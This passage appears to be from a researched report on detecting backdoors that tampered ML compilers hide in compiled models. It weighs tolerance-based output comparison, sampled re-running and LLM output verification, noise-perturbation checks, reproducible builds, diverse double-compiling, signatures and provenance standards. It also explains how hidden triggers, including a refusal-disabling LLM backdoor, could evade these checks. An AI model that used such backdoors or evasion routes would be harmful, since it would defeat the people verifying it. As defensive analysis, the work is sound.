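A good tolerance is slightly above the deviation that honest compilation produces, but that deviation varies a lot between settings. Chen and colleagues measured deviations from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶. Their noisiest setting, a ResNet-34 compiled with torch.compile for a CPU, deviated nearly 80,000 times as much as the quietest, a VGG model compiled with TVM for a GPU. A tolerance that suits the ResNet-34 would be far too loose for the VGG model.

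*TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operator. It runs 50 inputs through each model, records how each operator's errors are distributed across inputs and hardware, takes the largest values and adds a safety margin. It also calculates theoretical limits on the rounding error, which hold on any hardware but are looser than the measured tolerances.

The exact tolerance hardly matters for ImpNet, which leaves clean outputs unchanged and completely replaces triggered ones. It matters more if the attacker needs only a small change. A deviation well within the tolerance can still change the label when the top two scores are nearly tied, so the defender should compare labels as well as scores.

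Labels sometimes differ by accident, though. In tests by Chen and colleagues on normally trained models, the original and compiled versions chose different labels for up to 6 in 10,000 images. At that rate, a service processing a million images a day would get 600 false alarms. Most are presumably near ties between labels, which the defender can recognise from the source model's scores. A label with a very low score from the source model is much more suspicious.

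### Testing before deployment

Before deployment, the defender can find a trigger only by luck. Suppose each test is one independent, random draw from the 9⁷ = 4,782,969 patterns that the text trigger could use. A million tests then give

1,000,000 / 4,782,969 ≈ 0.21

expected hits, and about a 19% chance of at least one. A 95% chance would take about 14 million tests.

Even these figures are too favourable to the defender, because they assume the defender knows the trigger's style and writes every test to fit it. Ordinary test sentences would almost never contain the pattern. For the 300-bit image trigger, a million draws give about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵ expected hits. A billion draws a second since the Big Bang would give only about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴.

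Metamorphic testing doesn't solve this problem. The tester changes the source model in ways that shouldn't affect its answers, compiles both versions and checks that they agree. According to Clifford and colleagues, this is effective at finding compiler bugs but would find no discrepancy whether or not ImpNet was present. Suppose a tester adds 5 and then subtracts 5 in the running example. A tampered compiler inserts the same trigger test into both versions, so both output 0.8 at x = 6 and 9 at x = 7, agreeing even if the tester happens to try the trigger.

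Other tools try to reconstruct the trigger. They typically adjust an arbitrary pattern in small steps, keeping changes that push the model towards a different label. This can work for a backdoor in the weights, where a partly correct trigger often has a partial effect. But ImpNet's detector requires an exact match. A pattern with 299 of the 300 values right has no more effect than one with none right, so the search has nothing to guide it. Running such a tool on the source model also fails, because that model has no trigger.

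### Checking live inputs

An attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. A defender who also runs every live input on a trusted copy will therefore test the trigger when it arrives, even if it is too long for them to have found themselves.

Running the compiled and uncompiled versions can expose the crafted models of Chen and colleagues, which a graph comparison can't, because the trigger has no effect on the uncompiled version. Using a second compiled copy instead of the uncompiled one is less reliable, since some of these models respond to the trigger under several compilers and both copies could give the same wrong answer.

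In *MVTEE*, Qin and Gu (2025) built a system that compares several versions of a model while it is in use. The system splits the model into parts, builds versions of each part with tools such as ONNX Runtime and TVM, and runs them in parallel in protected areas of the processor. After each part, a monitor compares the results, using thresholds that allow for the normal noise between those versions. By default, all versions must agree. In a faster mode, the model continues once a majority agree, and the monitor checks the slower versions when they finish.

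Qin and Gu designed this system for software vulnerabilities and hardware faults. They excluded backdoors and flaws in the tools that build the versions, so they did not test it against a malicious compiler. The system would probably catch ImpNet if only TVM were compromised, because the ONNX Runtime version would give the normal answer. It would not catch a malicious exporter, since all versions come from the same ONNX file. To save computation, the operator can run multiple versions of only the most sensitive parts, but a malicious compiler could then act in a part that has only one version.

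Running a second copy of the model roughly doubles the computation, and using the slower, uncompiled model as that copy adds even more. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes re-running a large language model to check every answer as "prohibitively expensive".

### Re-running a sample

A cheaper option is to re-run a random share p of the inputs. If the attacker uses the trigger k times, the chance that the defender re-runs at least one of those inputs is

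1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share re-run | Trigger used once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling works well against someone who uses the backdoor regularly, for instance to get spam past a filter. With a 1% sample, the chance of detection passes 50% at the 69th use. But an attacker who needs only one message to get through has a 99% chance of escaping the check. A defender who re-runs logged inputs later also discovers the attack only after it has happened.

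The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell which inputs the defender will check. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging every input, output and random seed, and re-running a secret random sample on an isolated server. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a network in which computers can't distinguish a check from a live request and must commit to their results before a random draw decides which positions to check.

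Rinberg and colleagues find sampling practical even when only 1% of messages are malicious. Their attacker needs a huge number of messages to smuggle out a model's weights, and they calculate how much traffic must be sampled to catch 1,000 malicious ones. An attacker with a hidden subgraph might never send that many.

### Language models that don't repeat themselves

Honest runs of the same language model can produce different text, and one different token can change everything that follows. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) compared 20 repeated runs on a graphics chip with the original runs. Four differed, so a check for identical text would have raised four false alarms.

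*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving the finished answer to a trusted copy of the model. The copy predicts each token from the tokens that actually came before it, so an early difference doesn't spread. It can process all positions at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating the answer. Checking 1% of answers this way would add about 0.2% to 0.3% to the computation.

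Language models usually add random noise to their scores when choosing a token. The main method in DiFR uses the same random seed for both copies, so they add the same noise. For each token, it then calculates

difference = z(token the trusted copy would choose) − z(token in the answer)

where z is the trusted copy's score with the noise added. The difference is zero when the tokens match, as over 98% did, and small when rounding has tipped a near tie.

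Karvonen and colleagues average these differences over many tokens and set the threshold using honest runs on different hardware. They report accuracy at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a copy with weights compressed to four bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the method could not reliably separate the smallest changes from the variation between honest setups.

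Those results are for faults that affect every answer. A hidden subgraph affects only triggered answers, which would barely change an average over thousands of normal tokens, so the defender should score each answer separately. A fixed phrase that the trusted copy would never produce should then be obvious. A backdoor that turns off refusals might be harder to catch. The trusted copy would assign very low probability to the first few words, but given the beginning of a harmful answer, it might predict much of the rest. In that case, a few very large differences would be more informative than the average.

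Honest answers also contain very large differences. Using a closely related score, Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1% of one model's honest tokens received the most suspicious score possible. If such tokens occur independently, about 39% of honest 500-token answers contain at least one. To reduce false alarms, the researchers also check whether the token was among the trusted model's top choices. They give the resulting false-positive rate as below 1% in their abstract but as 0.01% in their list of contributions. They did not test the method on hidden subgraphs, so neither figure measures how well it would detect one.

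DiFR's second method compares compressed summaries of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect the four-bit version. But it would probably miss a subgraph like ImpNet's, which replaces the final output without changing the internal values.

### Making the runs identical

Some researchers try to remove the noise so that a checker only has to test whether two outputs are equal. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that produces bit-for-bit identical output on every honest run. *LLM-42* (2026) presents a method that generates tokens quickly, then replays them in a fixed order of arithmetic before the user receives them.

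Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Hawkeye* how several Nvidia chips order and round the additions in a matrix multiplication, so that an ordinary processor can reproduce the result. In one example, the same short calculation gives 0 on one chip and 0.0020 on another. Their simulation matched the chips exactly in 100,000 random multiplications, but they have not yet built it into a complete model.

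Two runs match exactly only if they do the same arithmetic in the same order, which usually means running the same compiled artifact. If that artifact contains a hidden subgraph, both runs include it, and their outputs match even when the trigger is present. Matching outputs can therefore show that a server ran the expected file, but not that the compiler added no hidden subgraph. Comparing the compiled model with the source model still requires a tolerance, because ordinary constant folding changes the last digits of the output.

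A checker can use a cryptographic proof instead of running the model, but producing the proof is still very slow. In a test of *Seal, Then Sample* on Llama-2-70B, one inference and its proof took 13.9 hours, while checking the proof took 46 seconds. The proof covered only five of the computation's 163 chunks. If those five were chosen at random, they would include a given altered chunk about 3% of the time.

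### Running each input again with noise

Someone who downloads a precompiled model may have no trusted copy to compare it with. In that case, Clifford and colleagues suggest running the suspect model twice on each input, once normally and once with slight random noise added. The noise breaks an exact pattern like ImpNet's but should hardly change the output of an untampered model, so completely different outputs suggest a backdoor. In the running example, changing x from 7 to 7.01 moves the source model's output from 0.9 to 0.901, but the tampered build's output falls from 9 to 0.901.

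The two runs must be completely separate. If the defender compiled one program that performed both, a tampered compiler could put the backdoor into the combined program. The check therefore doubles either the running time or the hardware. Clifford and colleagues think this overhead might be acceptable for high-security uses but is probably too high for many others, such as phones. They do not report testing the idea. The check is also harder to apply to text, because a word cannot be altered slightly in the way a pixel can be brightened. A defender could insert a comma or swap in a synonym to disrupt the trigger's spacing, but this might change the meaning.

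The attacker can respond with a trigger that survives noise. Clifford and colleagues suggest an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for the detector to recognise the pattern even if some values have changed. Storing each bit of the 300-bit trigger three times would still leave 100 independent bits, or about 10³⁰ patterns. With such a trigger, both runs would give the attacker's answer, and the check would find nothing wrong. A trusted copy does not have this weakness, because it has no detector for the trigger to activate.

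The researchers did not build a noise-resistant trigger, but the cup that activates HiddenLayer's edited object detector is similar, because a cup is still recognizable in a slightly noisy image.

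## How can a build be trusted without inspecting the compiled model?

A defender who can't read the compiled model can still check how it was built. They need to know which source model and compiler produced it, and whether that compiler can be trusted. Established software security measures work well for identifying the source model and compiler, but most of them assume the compiler is trustworthy.

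### Rebuilding the model

A build is reproducible if the same inputs and tools always give the same output, bit for bit. If the publisher of a reproducible build releases the source model, compiler version and settings, anyone can compile the model again and compare a hash of the result with a hash of the published file. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) points out that users then don't have to trust the original build machine or the people who ran it.

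This would expose a publisher who edited the compiled graph or used a different compiler from the one they named, but not a tampered compiler that everyone uses. If ten people compile the running example with the same tampered compiler, they all get the same eight operations and the same hash, and all ten models output 9 when x is 7.

Rebuilding on different machines helps a little. The script in the XZ attack ran only under certain build conditions, so a comparison with a build made under other conditions might have revealed it. Comparing builds doesn't help if the compiler inserts the subgraph on every machine, because every build will contain it.

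### Why honest builds differ

Changing one byte of a file changes its hash, so comparing hashes doesn't show whether a difference is harmless or an attack. Arko and Asad list several common causes of harmless differences in ordinary software. Compilers embed timestamps, parallel build steps finish in varying order, and linkers, which join compiled pieces into one program, record full file paths.

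Autotuning in model compilers is another reason two builds can differ. According to OpenXLA, XLA's autotuner runs several candidate kernels on the graphics chip during compilation and keeps the fastest. Their times can differ by only a few microseconds, so the chip's temperature, its clock speed or other work on the machine can change which kernel it picks. The kernels may also add numbers in different orders, in which case the two builds give slightly different answers.

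The main compilers for graphics chips offer ways to remove this randomness:

| Compiler | What varies | How to make it repeatable | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLA | the kernel that wins the timing test | reuse saved choices, or turn autotuning off | the rebuilder needs the saved choices, or the code may be slower |
| TensorRT | the choice between implementations with similar timings | save the choices in an editable cache and assign them in the next build | the rebuilder needs the cache |
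| torch.compile | kernels and settings chosen by benchmarks | turn on deterministic mode | the code is usually slower |

XLA can also stop with an error if a saved choice is missing, instead of running a new timing test. A rebuilder can probably accept these saved choices from an untrusted publisher, because they select among kernels that the rebuilder's own compiler supplies.

The rebuilder may also need the right hardware. By default, a TensorRT engine works only on the type of device that built it, according to Nvidia's *Advanced Topics*. A compatibility mode covers a wider range of chips but excludes some of the fastest implementations.

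These settings are mainly meant to make numerical results repeatable. Nvidia's *Precision Control* describes the problem as engines not returning bit-identical results, and PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* documents a mode that avoids benchmarks "that affect numerics". A hash comparison is stricter because every timestamp and file path in the artifact must match too.

Even getting repeatable results can require specific settings. drisspg (2025) corrected earlier advice about FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for the attention layers of language models. The settings recommended earlier made outputs repeatable, but repeatable gradients, which are needed for training but not for running a finished model, also required deterministic mode.

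### Diverse double-compiling

Rebuilding a compiler from its source requires another compiler, which raises the same problem of trust. Diverse double-compiling uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the first. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in 1998. Wheeler worked out the details and gave the first public demonstration in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010, first published in 2005). His doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), is on the same technique.

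Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s its published source code and T the second compiler. Write c(s, X) for the result of compiling s with X. The method has four steps:

1. *Check that A reproduces itself.* Compile s with A. The result, c(s, A), should be identical to A.
2. *Compile the source with the second compiler.* This gives B₁ = c(s, T).
3. *Compile the source again with the result.* This gives B₂ = c(s, B₁).
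4. *Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.*

B₁ and A normally contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if A, like B₁, implements the source code s faithfully, the two should translate any program the same way. When they compile s itself, both should produce A.

Thompson's compiler would pass step 1 because it copies its malicious code into each new version of itself. It would fail step 4. The malicious code is in A but not in s, and A does not run in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot put the code into B₂.

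Wheeler's argument depends on four assumptions:

- The second compiler, the machines and the comparison program are trustworthy for this task, and the tester has obtained A and s safely.
- T interprets everything in s in the way that A's developers intended.
- All options and other inputs that affect the output are the same in both builds.
- The compiler that s describes is deterministic.

T can contain backdoors, as long as none would affect this test in the same way as a backdoor in A, so an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers. Wheeler suggests making that less likely by choosing a T with a separate history, ideally from before A existed, and running it on a different kind of machine. T can be very slow, since it has only one program to compile.

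For the demonstration, Wheeler used GCC to check tcc, a small C compiler. He had to deal with differences in how the two compilers handled certain numbers, including high-precision constants.

If the files match, everything in A comes from its source. The match does not show that the source is safe, and it applies only to that exact binary, so an attacker could still distribute a different one under the same name.

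### Applying the method to a model compiler

The hashes of a model compiled with TVM and with XLA would differ even if neither compiler had been tampered with, so the much simpler test of comparing them would not work. The two compilers group operations into kernels and arrange tensors differently, and they generate different instructions. In the running example, one might store the new constant as 0.2 and the other as 0.20000002. Diverse double-compiling avoids this problem because it finally compares the outputs of two compilers built from the same source code.

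TVM doesn't compile itself, so a defender would have to apply the method to the C++ compiler that builds it. The full check would then be:

1. Use diverse double-compiling to check the C++ compiler.
2. Build TVM and LLVM from their public source with that compiler, and compare the results with the binaries in use.
3. Compile the model with saved autotuning choices, and compare the result with the published artifact.

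Alternatively, the defender could build TVM's source with two unrelated C++ compilers and have both copies of TVM compile the model. The copies would contain different machine code but should produce identical artifacts. This is easier, but it has to be repeated for each model. It would also fail if the two copies rounded a number differently when folding constants, a problem similar to one Wheeler had with tcc.

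No published work seems to have tried either check on a machine-learning compiler. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated an insertion by editing a Python function in TVM, so a simpler comparison of the installed Python files with the official ones would reveal the change.

Much of the code for graphics chips is proprietary, which is a harder problem. XLA's candidates include kernels from cuBLAS and cuDNN, libraries that Nvidia distributes as binaries, so outsiders can't rebuild them. For proprietary software, Wheeler proposes that a widely trusted organisation run the check privately and publish the hashes of the source and binary, but users would then depend on that organisation.

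### What a signature covers

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds the signing key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 4 April 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any format or size. The tool supports ordinary keys and certificates as well as Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, it lists the model's files with a hash of each. To verify a Sigstore signature, a user specifies the identity they expect.

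Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. According to Google (2025), signing lets users verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers created.

Compilation produces a new file, so a developer's signature on the source model doesn't cover the compiled artifact. If the developer signs the artifact, the signature covers whatever the compiler put in it, including a hidden subgraph. Clifford and colleagues similarly object that a user who relies on a signature still has to trust the signer's whole supply chain.

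Signing the source model is still worthwhile. It would reveal any later edit to the signed files, and it gives a defender a reliable starting point for a graph comparison.

The signature format may eventually carry more information. In June 2025, OpenSSF, the open-source security group behind the project, was working on this with another industry coalition (OpenSSF, 2025). Its examples of what could be added included training data sources, the model version, the hardware used and compliance details, but not the compiler.

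### Do the standards require a record of the compiler?

Provenance records describe how a file was made, which signatures alone do not. The main specification is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now in version 1.2. The build platform records the source, the settings and a hash of the output, usually in a signed statement that follows the in-toto standard. SLSA has three levels for builds. The first requires this record to exist, and the higher levels make it harder to forge.

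None of these levels requires a complete record of the tools. A release candidate of SLSA's provenance format requires the record at Level 3, the highest, to include every setting that an outside user can control. These settings can include compiler flags. In an example from SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, an attacker uses a custom flag to add malicious behaviour, and a verifier rejects the build because the flag was unexpected.

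The compiler belongs in a separate list of the files that the build needed. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* includes toolchains in this list where the build system can observe them. But version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, as quoted by ralphbean in *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM?*, requires only a "best effort" to make the list complete, even at Level 3. SLSA also recommends its record format but does not require it. A compiled model can therefore reach Level 3 even if its record does not identify the compiler.

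A verifier may not be expected to check a compiler that comes preinstalled on the build platform. *package v1*, the documentation for an in-toto software library, explains that settings the platform controls need no verification "because the build system is already trusted". SLSA also rates each artifact separately from its dependencies, so a Level 3 model could come from a compiler that meets no SLSA level.

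A draft addition to SLSA would cover the build environment. SLSA's *build env track basics* lists signed provenance for the build image (the prepared system on which the build runs) as a requirement of the first level, and evidence from the hardware as a requirement of the third. When the compiler is part of that image, a verifier could trace where the compiler came from.

A record that names the compiler is useful even if nobody suspects the compiler at the time. If researchers later discover that one release of TVM was malicious, model owners can search their records and recompile the affected models. But the record doesn't help researchers discover the tampering, because a record of the tampered running example would correctly list the source model, the tampered compiler's hash and the artifact's hash.

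### Builds attested by hardware

An ordinary provenance record is only as reliable as the platform that wrote it. Arko and Asad built Kettle to get the evidence from the processor instead. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from other software. A build works as follows:

1. The processor starts an isolated virtual machine and computes a hash of the software it loads, called the launch measurement.
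2. Kettle runs the build inside this machine. It records the source version, dependencies, toolchain, environment and hashes of the output files.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the launch measurement and a hash of Kettle's record.
4. The user checks the signature, compares the launch measurement with the expected value, and checks that the hashes match the record and the files.

The user doesn't have to repeat the build, so it doesn't have to be deterministic. This could suit model compilers, because they could keep autotuning and the speed it provides. But the isolated machine would need a graphics chip to run the timing tests, and Kettle's evidence comes from AMD and Intel processors.

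The user also needs to know which launch measurement to expect. Arko and Asad made Kettle and its virtual machine image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild them from public source to get this measurement, but few people will. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of software for such hardware, notes that most end users lack the expertise to audit the source and derive a trusted value.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) adapts the idea to software whose owner wants to keep it secret. The certificate links hashes of the source and build settings to a measurement of the result, without revealing the source, settings or result. The build program must be open source and reproducible, or its binaries must be public. A company could use this to show that a secret model went through a known compiler, but outsiders could not compare the graphs because they would not have the source model.

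Hardware attestation protects the build from the people who run the computers, unless they physically attack the chip, but it does not protect against the compiler. Arko and Asad do not try to prove that a compiler is correct or that dependencies are free of backdoors. If a user runs a tampered copy of TVM in the isolated machine, the processor will sign an accurate report of a malicious build.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes using cryptographic proofs to show that a particular compiler turned a particular source program into a particular binary. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the build or trust special hardware. However, a malicious compiler that runs exactly as written also produces a valid proof.

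### Reviewing or verifying the compiler

Somebody therefore has to examine the compiler itself. Clifford and colleagues think that auditing its source could stop ImpNet only if the attacker contributes a new backend or optimization pass. Auditing the public source does not protect someone who installs a tampered binary. A reproducible build of the compiler would solve this by showing that the binary matches the audited source.

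Automated scanners can't replace auditors because they check for mistakes such as writing past the end of a memory buffer, and ImpNet's insertion code contains none. It is ordinary compiler code that adds operations to a graph, except that the operations are unwanted. Clifford and colleagues conclude that only a manual, line-by-line review would catch it, and that such reviews are rare for tools this complex. They urge compiler teams to watch their source closely, even if that means supporting fewer chips.

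The reviewers must also check every version of the compiler's source. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in one release of a compiler's source and disappears from the next. If the compiler compiles itself, the code can survive in the binary. A model compiler wouldn't pass the code on like this, but every model compiled with the bad release would keep its hidden subgraph until someone recompiled it with a clean release.

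A formally verified compiler would remove the need to review each pass manually, because a proof that it always translates correctly also rules out a hidden subgraph. Such a compiler exists for C, but not for all of TVM or XLA. A complete proof for either would have to include the lower-level compilers it uses. Wheeler cites an argument by Goerigk that the proof must also cover the compiler's own binary.

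Clifford and colleagues add two reservations about verified compilers. Users must also trust the software that helps construct and check the proofs. They also cite D'Silva and colleagues, who showed that a correct optimization can still weaken security. For instance, a compiler may delete an instruction that erases a password from memory, because the program never reads that memory again. This second reservation matters less here, because deleting the instruction leaves the program's output unchanged, whereas a hidden subgraph works by changing the output.

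### Compiling one layer at a time

Clifford and colleagues also consider compiling each layer separately, so that the compiler never handles the model's input and final output together. A tampered compiler could get around this by passing the trigger from layer to layer.

Using a different compiler for each layer would make a targeted backdoor harder to insert, because the attacker would have to infect all of them. Clifford and colleagues advise against it because each additional compiler gives attackers another program to target, and they argue that an infected compiler for the first layer could do serious damage alone. Code inserted there would have access to the trigger but not the final output. It could easily ruin the answer by corrupting the first layer's results, but producing a particular label would require information about how the later layers respond. Using separate compilers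 would also prevent any optimization that spans two layers.

### Is provenance enough?

After reviewing these defences, Clifford and colleagues conclude that "the only solution is true provenance in model compilation". They advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and any proprietary compiler that they can't verify. They acknowledge that this may make models slower.

Rahaman and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that signatures and reproducible builds authenticate a package but do not constrain what it does to tensors at runtime. A signed, reproducibly built optimizer could still read gradients and change weights, as their own malicious extension does. Because legitimate optimizers use the same kinds of operation, even a reviewer with the source might not recognise the attack.

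The two groups mean different things by provenance, so they disagree less than they seem to. Rahaman and colleagues criticise records of where a package came from, which SLSA also provides. For Clifford and colleagues, a compiled program has provenance only if someone can prove that its machine code still computes what the original algorithm did, which is rarely possible. Such a proof would by definition rule out a hidden subgraph, but signatures, build records and hardware reports don't provide one. That would require a verified compiler or translation validation that extends to machine code.

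Even that proof would cover only the compiled file. Rahaman and colleagues' extension can act while the model runs, so a defender would need similar assurance about the runtime. Clifford and colleagues call for provenance along the entire pipeline, including the hardware specification, but they do not say who would check a third-party extension or how.
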